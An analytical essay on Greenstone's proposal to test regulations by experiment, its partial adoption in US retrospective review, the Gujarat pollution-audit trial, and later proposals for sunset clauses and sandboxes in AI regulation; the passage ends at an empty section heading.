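# Michael Greenstone's "persistent regulatory experimentation" and its use for AI rules

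## The 2009 proposal to test regulations

In 2009, the American economist Michael Greenstone proposed "persistent regulatory experimentation," under which the United States would write every regulation so that researchers could measure its effects. An independent board would judge the measurements, and the government would then extend the rules that work and repeal those that fail. Greenstone had mainly environmental, health, labor and safety rules in mind. Legislators and scholars concerned with artificial intelligence have since turned to several of the same tools, often without referring to him.

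Greenstone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later at the University of Chicago, wrote the proposal for the Tobin Project, an organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tries to bring academic research into public policy. In the fall of 2008, during the financial crisis, the Tobin Project asked leading social scientists for short essays on regulation. It wanted concrete proposals with few footnotes, and it gave the writers weeks rather than the months or years academics usually take. Moss and Cisternino (2009) collected the seven essays in *New Perspectives on Regulation* and introduced Greenstone's as the "experimental perspective". His chapter, which is about fifteen pages long, shows some signs of haste. It describes the proposal in general terms and leaves out much of the legal detail.

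### Judging rules when least is known

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a rule's good and bad effects in one unit, usually money, to see which is larger. Some form of it already lay behind most federal regulatory decisions when Greenstone wrote *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, existed partly to check it. Greenstone objected that agencies carried out a prospective analysis, an estimate of costs and benefits made before a rule takes effect, and rarely looked again. At that stage, supporters claim large benefits and opponents claim ruinous costs, but the evidence that could settle the matter does not exist because nobody has seen the rule operate. Greenstone also wanted retrospective review, which examines a rule after it has been in force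 and ideally measures its effects.

His main example is the catalytic converter, which uses chemical reactions to clean exhaust. In the 1970s, new emission standards required American carmakers to install converters, and the industry lobbied hard against them. People commonly estimated the direct cost at up to $300 a car, but it came to about $165. The three big manufacturers warned that fuel economy would fall by as much as 20 percent, yet the first model with the required converter averaged 13.5 percent better fuel economy than its predecessor. Converters were also said to need replacing every 25,000 miles, but they still worked reasonably well after 50,000.

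The story is weaker evidence than Greenstone wanted. The bad forecasts he quotes came from companies with a stake in the outcome, so they are weak evidence of how well a disinterested government analyst would have done. The fuel figure compares one car model with its predecessor, which may have differed in other ways too, so it does not isolate the converter's effect by the standard of evidence Greenstone goes on to set.

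Greenstone had a similar problem with figures that the economist John Morrall had collected from agencies' own analyses. A rule requiring childproof lighters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while federal criteria for solid waste sites cost an estimated $100 billion for each. If those figures are right, the money that saves one life under the waste rule could save a million lives elsewhere. But Greenstone immediately added that the numbers are probably not credible, since they come from prospective analyses. If the estimates are unreliable, so is the million-to-one gap. He can still make the more modest point that the government cannot tell which of its rules are good value for money.

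### What would have happened without the rule

Suppose a city adopts a rule against air pollution and its death rate falls. To know whether the rule caused the fall, one would need the city's death rate in the same years without the rule. That death rate is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people or firms without the rule. If Y₁ is the city's death rate with the rule and Y₀ is its death rate without it, the effect of the rule is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two numbers can be observed, because a city cannot have a rule and lack it at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

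A rule that covers the whole country at once leaves no unaffected group for comparison. If a rule covers only some people, researchers can compare them with the rest, but the two groups may have differed from the start. The measured difference is then the effect of the rule plus selection bias, the gap that would have existed without the rule. Greenstone's example is job training. People who sign up for a course may differ from those who do not in ways that surveys don't record, and a simple comparison attributes the resulting gap to the course.

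*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011), which argues for testing statutes and regulations through random assignment, gives sharper examples. Researchers using existing school data in Kenya found that flip charts raised test scores, but a trial that handed out the charts at random found no effect. In a study of American school-choice lotteries, winners did better than students who had never entered, which seemed to show that the schools helped. But the winners did no better than students who had entered and lost, so the difference came from the motivation to enter and not from the school.

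A randomized trial removes selection bias by choosing at random who is subject to a rule. If the groups are large enough, they will resemble each other in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the rule. Greenstone called this the gold standard and cited trials of job training, smaller school classes and indoor air pollution as evidence that it works well outside medicine. Where random assignment isn't possible, he accepted a quasi-experiment, a comparison in which something else, such as a cut-off score, splits similar cases into regulated and unregulated. Researchers then have to assume that whatever split the cases has no other connection with the outcome, and they have to defend that assumption in each case.

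### The Superfund example

Greenstone's example of a quasi-experiment came from his own research on the Superfund program. Congress created the program in 1980, after the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, to clean up the country's most dangerous waste sites. In the first year, groups and individuals referred 14,697 sites to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which cut the list to 690 but had money for only 400. To choose among them, the agency scored each site from 0 to 100 on how toxic the chemicals were, how they might reach people through water or air, and how many people they might reach. It then ranked the sites by score, and the cutoff between the 400th and 401st was 28.5.

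Greenstone and Gallagher (2005), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, saw that this cut-off had created something close to an experiment. The EPA set it only after scoring the sites, so officials are unlikely to have adjusted scores to help favored sites qualify. The agency also regarded scores within four points of each other as indistinguishable. A site at 29 was therefore about as dangerous as a site at 28, yet only the first qualified for a federal clean-up. Greenstone and Gallagher tracked house prices around both kinds of site from 1980 to 2000, reasoning that people who value a clean-up will pay more to live near it. Because the EPA later rescored and admitted some sites that had missed the cut-off, the comparison relied on the variation that came from the original scores. As a check, they repeated it on the 227 sites that had scored between 16.5 and 40.5.

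They found that the clean-ups had almost no effect. An average clean-up cost about $43 million. To cover that, house prices would have had to rise by 13.8 percent within two miles of the site, or by 5.8 percent within three miles. In the most credible versions of the analysis, six of the eight estimates for these areas were negative and the largest gain was 2.3 percent. Rents, the supply of housing and the make-up of the local population also barely changed.

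The older method, which compares areas near Superfund sites with the rest of the country, produced the opposite result from much the same data. It showed a gain of 10.6 percent within three miles of a site, more than enough to cover the cost of the cleanups. This contrast is the best argument for Greenstone's proposal, because a government that used the weaker comparison would have judged the cleanups a success.

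Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011) challenged this result in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?*, using census data on individual blocks rather than the larger tracts Greenstone and Gallagher had used. They found that median house values rose by 19.0 percent within one kilometer of a cleaned site and by 5.8 percent within three. The benefits were large but very local, so measuring them over a wider area had diluted them. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins also objected that the earlier study measured whether a site had joined the Superfund list, which includes both cleaned sites and sites still awaiting cleanup, though Greenstone and Gallagher had looked separately at rents near cleaned sites and found little effect. Unlike the earlier study, theirs did not use the sites' original scores to guard against bias, so neighborhoods that were already improving could in principle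 have inflated their estimates. Still, Cassidy, Hill and Ma, in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups?*, found the same local pattern under a different federal waste program, with the gains concentrated among cheaper homes.

House prices also reflect only what buyers know and care about. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011) studied births in five large states and found that living near a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of congenital anomalies. Greenstone's later work thus found a harm that his housing study could not have captured. An official deciding the program's future in 2008 would have had a careful quasi-experiment pointing towards cheaper and less ambitious clean-ups, but three years later would have had good reason to hesitate. Anyone who wants evaluations to trigger repeal has to account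 for the possibility that later studies will find harms the earlier ones missed.

### The four steps

Greenstone wanted poor test results to trigger a rule's repeal. In the first of his plan's four steps, lawmakers would write statutes so that rules start on a small scale wherever possible. Starting small lets officials apply a rule to randomly chosen groups and compare several versions of it, and it limits the damage if the rule proves a mistake. States can also try different rules, and the federal government can adopt the successful ones; Greenstone mentions Massachusetts's health care program and California's strict environmental standards. Where random assignment is impossible, an objective score can determine who falls under the rule, as it did with Superfund.

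Abramowicz and colleagues are less enthusiastic about experiments by states. A state adopts a policy for its own reasons, which reintroduces selection bias, and it may prefer to leave the burden of trying something new to its neighbors. They would prefer to assign policies at random to states that consent.

The same first step covers money and data for testing rules. Greenstone suggested an executive order requiring every new regulation to provide for data collection. Independent researchers from universities or private firms would evaluate the regulations. The government would then publish the data, with all identifying details removed, so that outsiders could repeat the analysis and expose mistakes.

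The proposal then calls for a regulatory review board of respected professionals and academics with no stake in the result. Agencies already evaluate their own programs, but people who have spent years on a rule seldom conclude that it failed. The board would review the available studies, pay for more where necessary, decide whether each rule passes a cost-benefit test, and repeal those that fail. Its decisions would stand unless Congress and the president overruled them.

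Greenstone thought OIRA could not do this job because political appointees run it, most of the analyses it reviews are done before rules take effect, and agencies don't have to base those analyses on credible evidence. He proposed moving some of its functions to an independent, bipartisan commission, which would find rules worth evaluating, assign the evaluators and convene panels to pass judgment. He modeled the panels on the groups of scientists who decide which research grants the National Institutes of Health should fund.

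The third step is the most forceful. Every rule would carry a date by which the board must assess it, and would lapse if the board missed that date. A provision that ends a rule unless it is reviewed or renewed by a set date is called a sunset clause. Greenstone wanted to stop rules from surviving merely because they are old. But if the board fell behind, or a hostile Congress denied it enough staff, good rules would lapse unexamined along with bad ones.

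The other half of the step, which Greenstone called "of at least equal importance", was to include a provision for expansion in every rule. If a rule began as a trial covering a few firms or places and the board found that it worked, the rule would automatically extend to every part of the economy where it belonged. This provision separates the plan from a scheme for cutting regulation. A sunset clause alone lets a rule's opponents wait for it to expire, but with an expansion provision they also stand to lose if the evidence supports the rule.

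Gubler's *Experimental Rules* (2014) also proposed rules that end automatically and exist to generate data, but the data would only inform a later decision, not determine it. Abramowicz and colleagues come closer to Greenstone's proposal with a "self-executing experiment," in which a statute specifies in advance what will happen to the law under each result. They see it as a bet between legislative factions, in which both sides have a reason to agree to the test because each expects to be proved right. Greenstone would let lawmakers exempt a rule from the whole process when politics matters more than evidence.

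The last step is a code of ethics for experiments on rules, with a board to enforce it. Greenstone's starting point for the code was the Nuremberg Code, which doctors adopted after the Nazi medical experiments. He modeled the board on the review boards that vet university research.

Several of these changes needed legislation, but he thought OIRA could begin almost immediately by adding a supplement to Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The supplement would explain what counts as credible evidence, require evaluation both before and after a rule took effect, and make approval of a rule depend on a small trial or at least a promise of a sound study later. The government adopted only part of this, through Executive Order 13563 in 2011, the year Greenstone revised his plan.

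### How far rules resemble drugs

Throughout, Greenstone compares the testing of regulations to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) process for testing drugs. A new drug goes through phases of testing that start with at most a few dozen people and gradually widen, and specialists then review the results. He asks why we should choose regulations less carefully than the drugs we take. The comparison is strongest as an argument for humility. Sponsors do not take a drug into large trials unless they think it works, yet by the FDA's account only about 25 to 30 percent of drugs in phase 3, the stage that yields most of the safety data, move on to the next. If experts with laboratory evidence are disappointed this often, regulators have little reason to be confident that their rules will work.

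Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who need not know whether the pill is real, a firm must know which rules bind it. Abramowicz and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because the point of testing a law is to learn how people behave when they know about it. They worry more that firms will behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, or will report misleading figures to try to influence the permanent rule. Having many participants weakens the motive to mislead, since no single firm can then do much to change the result.

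Effects also spread from one group to the other. If a test imposes a costly requirement on half the firms in an industry, the other half may win their customers, and the comparison no longer measures the effect of the rule alone. The remedy is to assign whole industries or regions to each group, but this leaves fewer units to compare and makes the test less precise. Short tests can also mislead because people respond to a temporary rule with temporary measures. Critics of early experiments with electricity prices that varied by time of day pointed out that households would buy suitable appliances only if they expected the prices to last.

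A deeper difference is who bears the burden of proof. Drug law keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Under Greenstone's scheme, a rule must be shown to work while the activity it restrains continues. This seems fair for a rule that imposes paperwork, but for a rule against a dangerous product it reverses the caution that makes the FDA an attractive model. Starting small reduces this problem only for the people inside the trial. The FDA is also a weak precedent for the review board's power, because keeping a company's drug off the market is very different from striking down rules that other public bodies have made.

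### Control groups and equal treatment

The most common objection to such experiments is that they deny some people a protection that officials expect to work. Greenstone answers that many programs lack the money to cover everyone, so some people will go without anyway, and a lottery is more transparent than political favor. He adds that in most cases nobody knows whether the rule is beneficial, so it is unclear which group is better off. The budget argument applies well to programs that provide something, such as training or a clean-up. It applies less well to rules that restrict private conduct, because applying such a rule to everyone may cost the government little extra.

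Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments may test laws on people without their individual consent. A government may already impose a lawful rule on the whole population without asking each person, and they see no reason why imposing the same rule on a randomly chosen part should require more. Medical experiments require consent, in their view, because forcing a drug on anyone violates a right over the body, whether or not the choice is random. They add that requiring consent would favor whatever law is in force. Drivers will volunteer for a higher speed limit but hardly any will volunteer for a lower one, so governments could test only more lenient rules. The opposing view, which they trace to Kant, is that an experiment uses people merely as a means to knowledge. They reply that any new policy of uncertain value does the same and produces less knowledge. They accept that a trial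 must stop once it is clear which rule is better.

Greenstone's chapter does not address equal treatment under law. The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and an experiment deliberately applies different laws to similar people. Abramowicz and colleagues rely on *Aguayo v. Richardson*, a 1973 federal appeals court decision in which Judge Henry Friendly held that a state need not choose between doing nothing and acting statewide. As long as an experiment does not single out a protected group, such as a race, the government needs only a rational basis for treating people differently, and wanting to learn from the experiment is enough.

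They also answer the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who condemned "checkerboard" statutes, such as a law that would forbid abortion only to women born in even years. A legislature that strikes such a compromise must endorse a principle for one group and reject it for the other. They argue that in an experiment, the need for information is a single principle that justifies how both groups are treated.

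Chien (2019), in *Rigorous Policy Pilots*, reviewed the case law and agreed that courts would probably uphold pilots that treat similar people differently, even at random, when they advance learning. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, was more cautious. In *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), ACUS accepted that the need for information may be a valid legal defense, but raised practical concerns that would remain even if courts upheld the trials. Regulating only some competitors can distort a market, firms may buy expensive equipment to comply with a rule that the agency drops when the trial ends, and members of the public would receive different levels of protection for their health or safety. ACUS concluded that such concerns may limit randomized methods to certain circumstances, and that agencies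 will generally find it more feasible to study variation that arises in other ways.

### Rules that nobody made

Greenstone acknowledged in his chapter that experimentation would not solve all regulatory problems. He thought it best suited to environmental, health, labor and safety rules, but cited studies of financial disclosure to show that it could apply more widely. He set aside moral objections to cost-benefit analysis, such as the charge that it puts a price on human life, because others had already debated them. To critics who say that analysts have too much freedom to choose their numbers, he replied that good experiments would leave them less. Experiments do limit that freedom when analysts estimate a rule's effects, but less so when they value those effects, because no trial can show what the effects are worth.

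Greenstone's most important admission is that his plan "does not directly tackle issues of regulatory omission". The board can examine only existing rules, so if a legislature ignores a danger, there is nothing to review and no finding that could trigger an expansion. Greenstone hoped the plan would help indirectly, by making lawmakers bolder about trying new rules because they would know that failed ones would disappear. He offered no evidence for this, and his own leading example suggests how important that benefit is. The government required catalytic converters despite inflated estimates of their cost. If those estimates had stopped it, there would have been no converters on the road to prove them wrong, and nothing in the plan would have revealed the mistake.

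## Government reviews and field trials, 2009 to 2025

### From the chapter to an executive order

In 2009, the year his chapter appeared, Greenstone became chief economist of President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Obama signed *Executive Order 13563* in January 2011, after Greenstone had left that post. It gave each agency 120 days to send OIRA a preliminary plan for periodically reviewing its significant existing rules to decide whether to modify, streamline, expand or repeal them.

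The Tobin Project said in *Regulatory Policy*, an account of its own influence, that the order drew on Greenstone's research. The order does not mention him, and retrospective review was not new. Every president since Jimmy Carter had told agencies to re-examine existing rules, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which Obama's supplemented, already required agencies to review their rules periodically.

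The documents that followed the order give the claim more support. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran OIRA, explained the order to agencies in a series of memoranda. In February, in *Executive Order 13563, "Improving Regulation and Regulatory Review"* (2011), he asked them to expand rules that work and to modify or repeal those that don't. That is close to Greenstone's wording, though Sunstein did not cite him. His April memorandum, *Retrospective Analysis of Existing Significant Regulations* (2011), and his June memorandum, *Final Plans for Retrospective Analysis of Existing Rules* (2011), each cite Greenstone's chapter in one footnote, as a source on randomized trials and quasi-experiments. So OIRA certainly knew Greenstone's work on methods, and his time in the White House makes a wider influence plausible. Elsewhere in its account, the Tobin Project described the reviews as "inspired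 in part" by his research, which fits the evidence better.

Obama left out the most forceful parts of the plan. He had agencies review their own rules instead of creating an independent board, and Sunstein asked only that they consider how to keep the reviewers sufficiently independent of the offices that wrote the rules. No rule would lapse if an agency failed to review it. Greenstone wanted a justification for keeping every rule, but Sunstein warned agencies not to question the value of rules simply because they were old. The order created no rights enforceable in court and did not bind independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

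Sunstein suggested trials but did not require them. In the passages that cite Greenstone, he asked agencies to write future rules in ways that would make evaluation easier, and to give "careful consideration" to testing their effects. Over the year he put more weight on cutting costs. In October, in *Implementation of Retrospective Review Plans* (2011), he asked agencies to give high priority to reforms that would promote growth and jobs, including those with the largest quantifiable savings. The template he attached for progress reports had a column for "anticipated savings" but none for a rule's actual effects.

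### Greenstone's revision

Later in 2011, Greenstone testified before a Senate task force on government performance chaired by Mark Warner. He praised Obama's order as a "revolutionary step in the right direction" and then asked for much of what it lacked, though in a milder form than he had proposed in 2009.

Under the revised plan, an agency issuing a new rule would name the benefits and costs it expected, such as fewer child deaths or lower business profits, and say how it would measure them. It would also set a date to review the rule, perhaps in five or ten years but preferably sooner. Existing rules would get similar deadlines. Naming the measures in advance makes it harder for an agency to pick whichever results make the rule look good.

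If the results differed from the forecast, the agency would have to begin a new rulemaking, the formal procedure for changing a regulation, by a set deadline. A rule that did better than expected might deserve strengthening, and one that did worse might need changes or repeal. Greenstone suggested that agencies post their deadlines online, but he thought it would probably be better to let courts compel an agency to act if it missed a deadline or ignored the results.

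He also replaced the board that could strike down rules with a research body modeled on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress budget analysis independent of the White House. The new body would evaluate major rules automatically and others at Congress's request. It would grade evidence with a checklist, giving more weight to randomized trials and natural experiments than to models and observational studies. Greenstone expected it to cost less than the CBO's budget of just under $50 million a year, compared with regulatory costs that he put in the hundreds of billions.

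The revision answers two objections to the 2009 plan. Good rules would no longer expire without review, and the power to change rules would stay with the agencies Congress gave it to. But Greenstone did not say how far results must differ from a forecast to require a new rulemaking. Almost every result will differ somewhat, so without a threshold agencies would have to reopen nearly every rule. They would also have a reason to make their forecasts vague, since vague forecasts are hard to contradict.

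### What the reviews changed

In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules between 2001 and 2006. Agencies were therefore reviewing rules more often than Greenstone's chapter suggests, but many of the reviews were not the kind he wanted. Most examined how well an agency was implementing a rule, and some were cursory. In one, the agency relied entirely on public comments, although the law listed four other factors to consider.

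When a statute or an order required a review, agencies most often decided to change nothing. Reviews they chose to start led to action more often. Timing was one reason. A 1980 law requires agencies to re-examine rules that weigh heavily on small businesses within ten years. The Agricultural Marketing Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, completed 11 such reviews and changed no rules as a result, but in nine cases it had already amended the rules "numerous times" before the review came due. Officials at the EPA and the Federal Communications Commission, by contrast, said their review cycles were too short for the effects of recent changes to appear. Both problems are reasons to avoid a single deadline for every rule, and Greenstone allowed the interval to vary in his testimony.

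After Obama's order, GAO published a second report, also called *Reexamining Regulations* (2014). GAO counted 665 planned reviews at 22 agencies, which had completed and acted on 246 of them by the end of August 2013. The agencies amended the text of their regulations in 225 cases (91 percent), took other action, such as revising guidance, in 18, and decided to do nothing in three.

The rate of change is high partly because agencies chose which rules to review. Sunstein had asked them to fill their plans with specific reforms, so an agency could list a change it already wanted to make and call the work a review. Customs officials, for instance, replaced newspaper notices about seized property with notices on a government website. In 44 cases, agencies were updating rules to match changes in statutes. In *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern distinguished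 studies that measure a rule's effects from reviews like these, which typically deal with paperwork and the loudest complaints. The 91 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what share of randomly chosen federal rules would need changing.

In *Learning from Experience* (2014), a report for ACUS, the Harvard economist Joseph Aldy wrote that agencies had identified tens of billions of dollars in projected savings. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expected savings of $5 billion over five years from relaxing requirements on hospitals. The Department of Labor expected $2.5 billion over the same period from matching its chemical warning labels to the international standard. The EPA stopped applying its oil storage rules to milk, a change that Aldy valued at about $650 million over five years and the Tobin Project at $700 million.

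The program was meant to replace forecasts with evidence, but all of these figures were projections of what changing a rule would save. Agencies quantified the savings in only 38 of the 246 completed reviews, and GAO did not check whether any of the reported outcomes had occurred. Agencies also used different time periods and did not always explain their methods, so GAO concluded that a reader could not work out the total. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, judged the administration's claim of more than $10 billion in savings "at least somewhat plausible," depending on the method. It also found that the paperwork changes in one set of Treasury plans would add more than 16,000 hours of work.

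Aldy could not say how much of the activity the order had caused, because no one knows what agencies would have done without it. He found that at most about 10 percent of recent economically significant rules, which typically affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, came from retrospective review. None of them included a plan for its own later evaluation. Sunstein had cited Greenstone when he asked agencies for such plans, and on this evidence they ignored the request.

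Aldy recommended that when agencies issue selected major rules, they describe how they will later measure the effects, using experiments or quasi-experiments where appropriate. He also wanted them to consider giving the review to officials who had not written or enforced the rule. Soon afterwards, in *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014), ACUS urged agencies to design new regulations to make later review easier. Outsiders have had trouble reviewing rules themselves. In *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022), the American Action Forum found that agencies often fail to publish all the assumptions and methods behind their original estimates, which leaves researchers without a clear forecast to check.

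### Two attempts at automatic expiry

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely (SUNSET) rule. It would have made most HHS regulations expire unless the department reviewed them. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Fading into the sunset* (2022) that the rule would have affected about 18,000 regulations.

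The department later set out the terms, and its reasons for abandoning them, in *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022). Each regulation would have expired five years after the SUNSET rule took effect, ten years after the regulation's adoption, or ten years after its last review, whichever came latest. The secretary could have postponed expiry once, for up to a year, if the public interest required it. A regulation's survival would have depended on whether the department had analyzed its effect on small businesses and other small organizations. A health regulation could therefore have lapsed for lack of this analysis, however many lives it saved, and the rule included no way to expand a successful regulation.

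The proposal drew more than 500 written comments, and almost all opposed it. The opponents included trade associations, doctors, tribal governments and consumer groups, so even many of the organizations that the department regulated did not want their rules to lapse. Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. The Biden administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, before it took effect.

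HHS gave two main objections, and both apply to sunset clauses in general. The first was that so many reviews would have pulled staff away from other work. The department estimated that withdrawing the rule would save about $70 million to $75 million a year in time officials and the public would have spent on reviews and comments. That estimate excludes the value of any improvements the reviews might have produced, so it does not show that they weren't worth doing.

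The other objection was that expiry favors repeal. An agency must normally justify repealing a rule, but under a sunset clause it only has to do nothing. The department concluded that it was unlawful to schedule thousands of regulations to expire without considering how important each one was or how much people relied on it. A missed deadline also takes protections away from people who were not responsible for meeting it.

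Supporters of expiry can answer that review duties without penalties achieve little. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Reexamining Rules* that without tracking, oversight and meaningful enforcement, agencies were unlikely to carry out many more reviews than they had under the 1980 law. The officials who wrote the SUNSET rule expected few regulations to expire, because the threat would get the reviews done, but their successors called this a misjudgment. This is a good argument for enforcement but a weaker one for expiry, because the court orders that Greenstone proposed in 2011 would put pressure on the agency while leaving the rule in force.

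Trump returned to the idea in April 2025, when he ordered agencies that regulate energy to add conditional sunset dates to many of their rules. An existing rule would expire a year after its sunset provision took effect unless the agency extended it, by up to five years at a time. Agencies had to invite public comment on a rule's costs and benefits before it lapsed, but comments are much weaker evidence than the measurements Greenstone had in mind. The one-year deadline was also much shorter than the SUNSET rule's minimum of five years, which leaves less time for a serious study and strengthens the objection about staff time.

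### The Gujarat audit trial

While American agencies were planning reviews, Greenstone and three other economists were testing a regulation in India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. The same conflict of interest can arise wherever companies hire their own auditors, including in AI. Some audits in Gujarat cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggested that auditors were inventing at least some of the readings.

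Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and kept the other 240 under the old one.

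Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Plants had paid about 24,000 under the old system. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

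In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the re-checks. This put the results for all pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average them into a single score for each auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

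The trial showed how unreliable the old audits were. Duflo and colleagues reported in a summary of the results that auditors under the old system found 7 percent of plants over the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent were. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but the re-checks found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

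Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors did not explain the difference. A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

These results show that any retrospective review that relies on official records can go wrong. A reviewer using the old audits would have concluded that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit and that the rule was working well. Greenstone's 2009 plan called for data collection and independent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were nominally independent and the regulator still received misleading data. Only unannounced checks by people the plants did not pay revealed the problem.

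Morgenstern thought natural experiments were hard to carry out in environmental protection because people are so reluctant to treat groups of the population differently. The Gujarat trial avoided much of this difficulty because every plant faced the same pollution limits, and only the way the state checked compliance varied. Regulators may therefore be able to randomize how they enforce a law even when they cannot randomize whom it protects.

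The experiment compared two ways of auditing and had no group without audits, so it can't show whether the audit requirement was worth having. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not use the random assignment to separate the effect of central payment from that of the re-checks, though other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

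Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, about three and a half years after the final pollution survey. An expansion provision like the one Greenstone proposed in 2009 would have made adoption automatic.

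## Proposals to test and expire AI rules, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, writers on AI policy proposed most of the tools in Greenstone's plan, but usually only one or two at a time, and they seldom mentioned him. His clearest influence came through the Gujarat audit trial, which researchers cited when they proposed how AI audits should work.

### Competing requirements and expiry dates

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has come closest to proposing randomized tests of AI rules. In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, he suggested that a statute could have some developers follow one set of steps when they test models or report on training, and others a different set. The legislature would compare the results and ideally move everyone to the better version. He does not cite Greenstone. Like the Gujarat trial, this design compares two kinds of regulation,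 so it could not show whether either is better than none. It also relies on the legislature to extend the better version, whereas Greenstone wanted a successful rule to spread automatically.

Frazier also proposes sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until the government meets stated conditions, such as staffing and funding the agency that will enforce it. *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives the example of California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court postponed them. He thinks lawmakers might have avoided this by tying the law's start to a minimum number of technical staff. But a sunrise clause also gives a law's opponents an easy way to block it, because the law never takes effect if the legislature never funds the agency.

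Frazier's typical sunset clause would end an AI law after two years unless legislators renewed it. He admits that such clauses often disappoint. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a careful review later, but the temporary law can become permanent if the politics shift or the evaluation omits something important. If the criteria for renewal are vague, companies cannot tell how much to spend on complying with a law that may soon expire. To address these problems, Frazier proposes setting objective criteria and having university AI law centers evaluate the results. His plan, like Greenstone's, relies on outside evaluators, but it has no board with the power to act on their findings.

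Where legislators reject a sunset clause, Frazier wants at least a retrospective review, citing Aldy. Agencies changed about 90 percent of the rules they reviewed, which Frazier takes as a sign that legislators will also often get AI laws wrong. The figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because agencies had largely chosen which rules to review.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, added that a statute should specify in advance who will review it, which measures count, and which findings require revision or repeal. This is close to what Greenstone told the Senate in 2011, though they do not cite him either. They doubt that legislatures will do this. Lawmakers would have to pay for evaluators and publicly reverse themselves, while voters tend to reward visible action.

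### Testing a product and testing a rule

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms try products under relaxed or adapted rules. It usually tests the product, whereas Greenstone wanted to test the rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the modern version in 2016, and more than 50 other countries have since set up sandboxes for financial technology. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) cited a study suggesting that the British scheme increased the capital firms raised over the next two years by 15 percent. That finding is useful to investors and start-ups, but it doesn't show whether the rules the scheme relaxed had been protecting customers.

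Brennen and Perault distinguished three designs. A policy experiment tries a new rule on existing products, and a sandbox tries a new product by relaxing existing rules. A "policy product trial," which they devised, tries a new rule and a new product together. They drafted four model bills, which would set up two sandboxes for online content moderation, a policy experiment on checking users' ages, and a policy product trial for generative AI. Without naming Greenstone, they traced the idea of policy experiments to the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses.

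The generative AI bill concerns liability. A US law known as Section 230 protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but not over content the platforms helped to create. Chatbots write their own answers, so the law probably doesn't protect their developers. Under the trial, a participating developer would be protected unless the plaintiff showed that the developer was solely responsible for the content, for example because its model had invented a defamatory claim. Participants would have to share data with an audit committee, which would publish annual reports on costs and benefits and recommend changes to the law.

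A sandbox has two weaknesses as a test of a rule. Companies volunteer for it, which invites selection bias, and Brennen and Perault describe no randomly chosen comparison group. The product and the rule also change together, so it is hard to say which caused a result. A regulator could fix the first problem by drawing lots among applicants and comparing the winners with the losers, as researchers did with school-choice lotteries. But that requires more applicants than places, and American sandboxes have struggled to attract participants.

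Brennen and Perault acknowledged that their trial would temporarily weaken consumer protection and might bring regulators too close to the industry. But they expected the results to help in court as well as in the legislature. The judge who blocked a California law on children's online safety repeatedly found that the state had not produced enough evidence linking the law's provisions to children's well-being. A policy trial could supply such evidence before a legislature passes a permanent law.

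### Rules designed for revision

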